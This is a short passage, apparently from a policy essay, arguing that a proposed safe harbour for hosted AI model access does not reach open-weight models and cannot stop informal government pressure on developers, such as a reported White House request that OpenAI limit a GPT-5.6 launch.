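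The design does not address open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access or keep a register of users. As open models approach the capability of closed ones, both a safe harbour for hosted access and the export orders it is meant to restrain will cover a shrinking share of the danger.

A safe harbour also cannot prevent informal pressure. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so without any known order. A statute could require officials to record such requests and report them to Congress, but a company that needs government contracts, chips or goodwill may still agree to a request made by phone.
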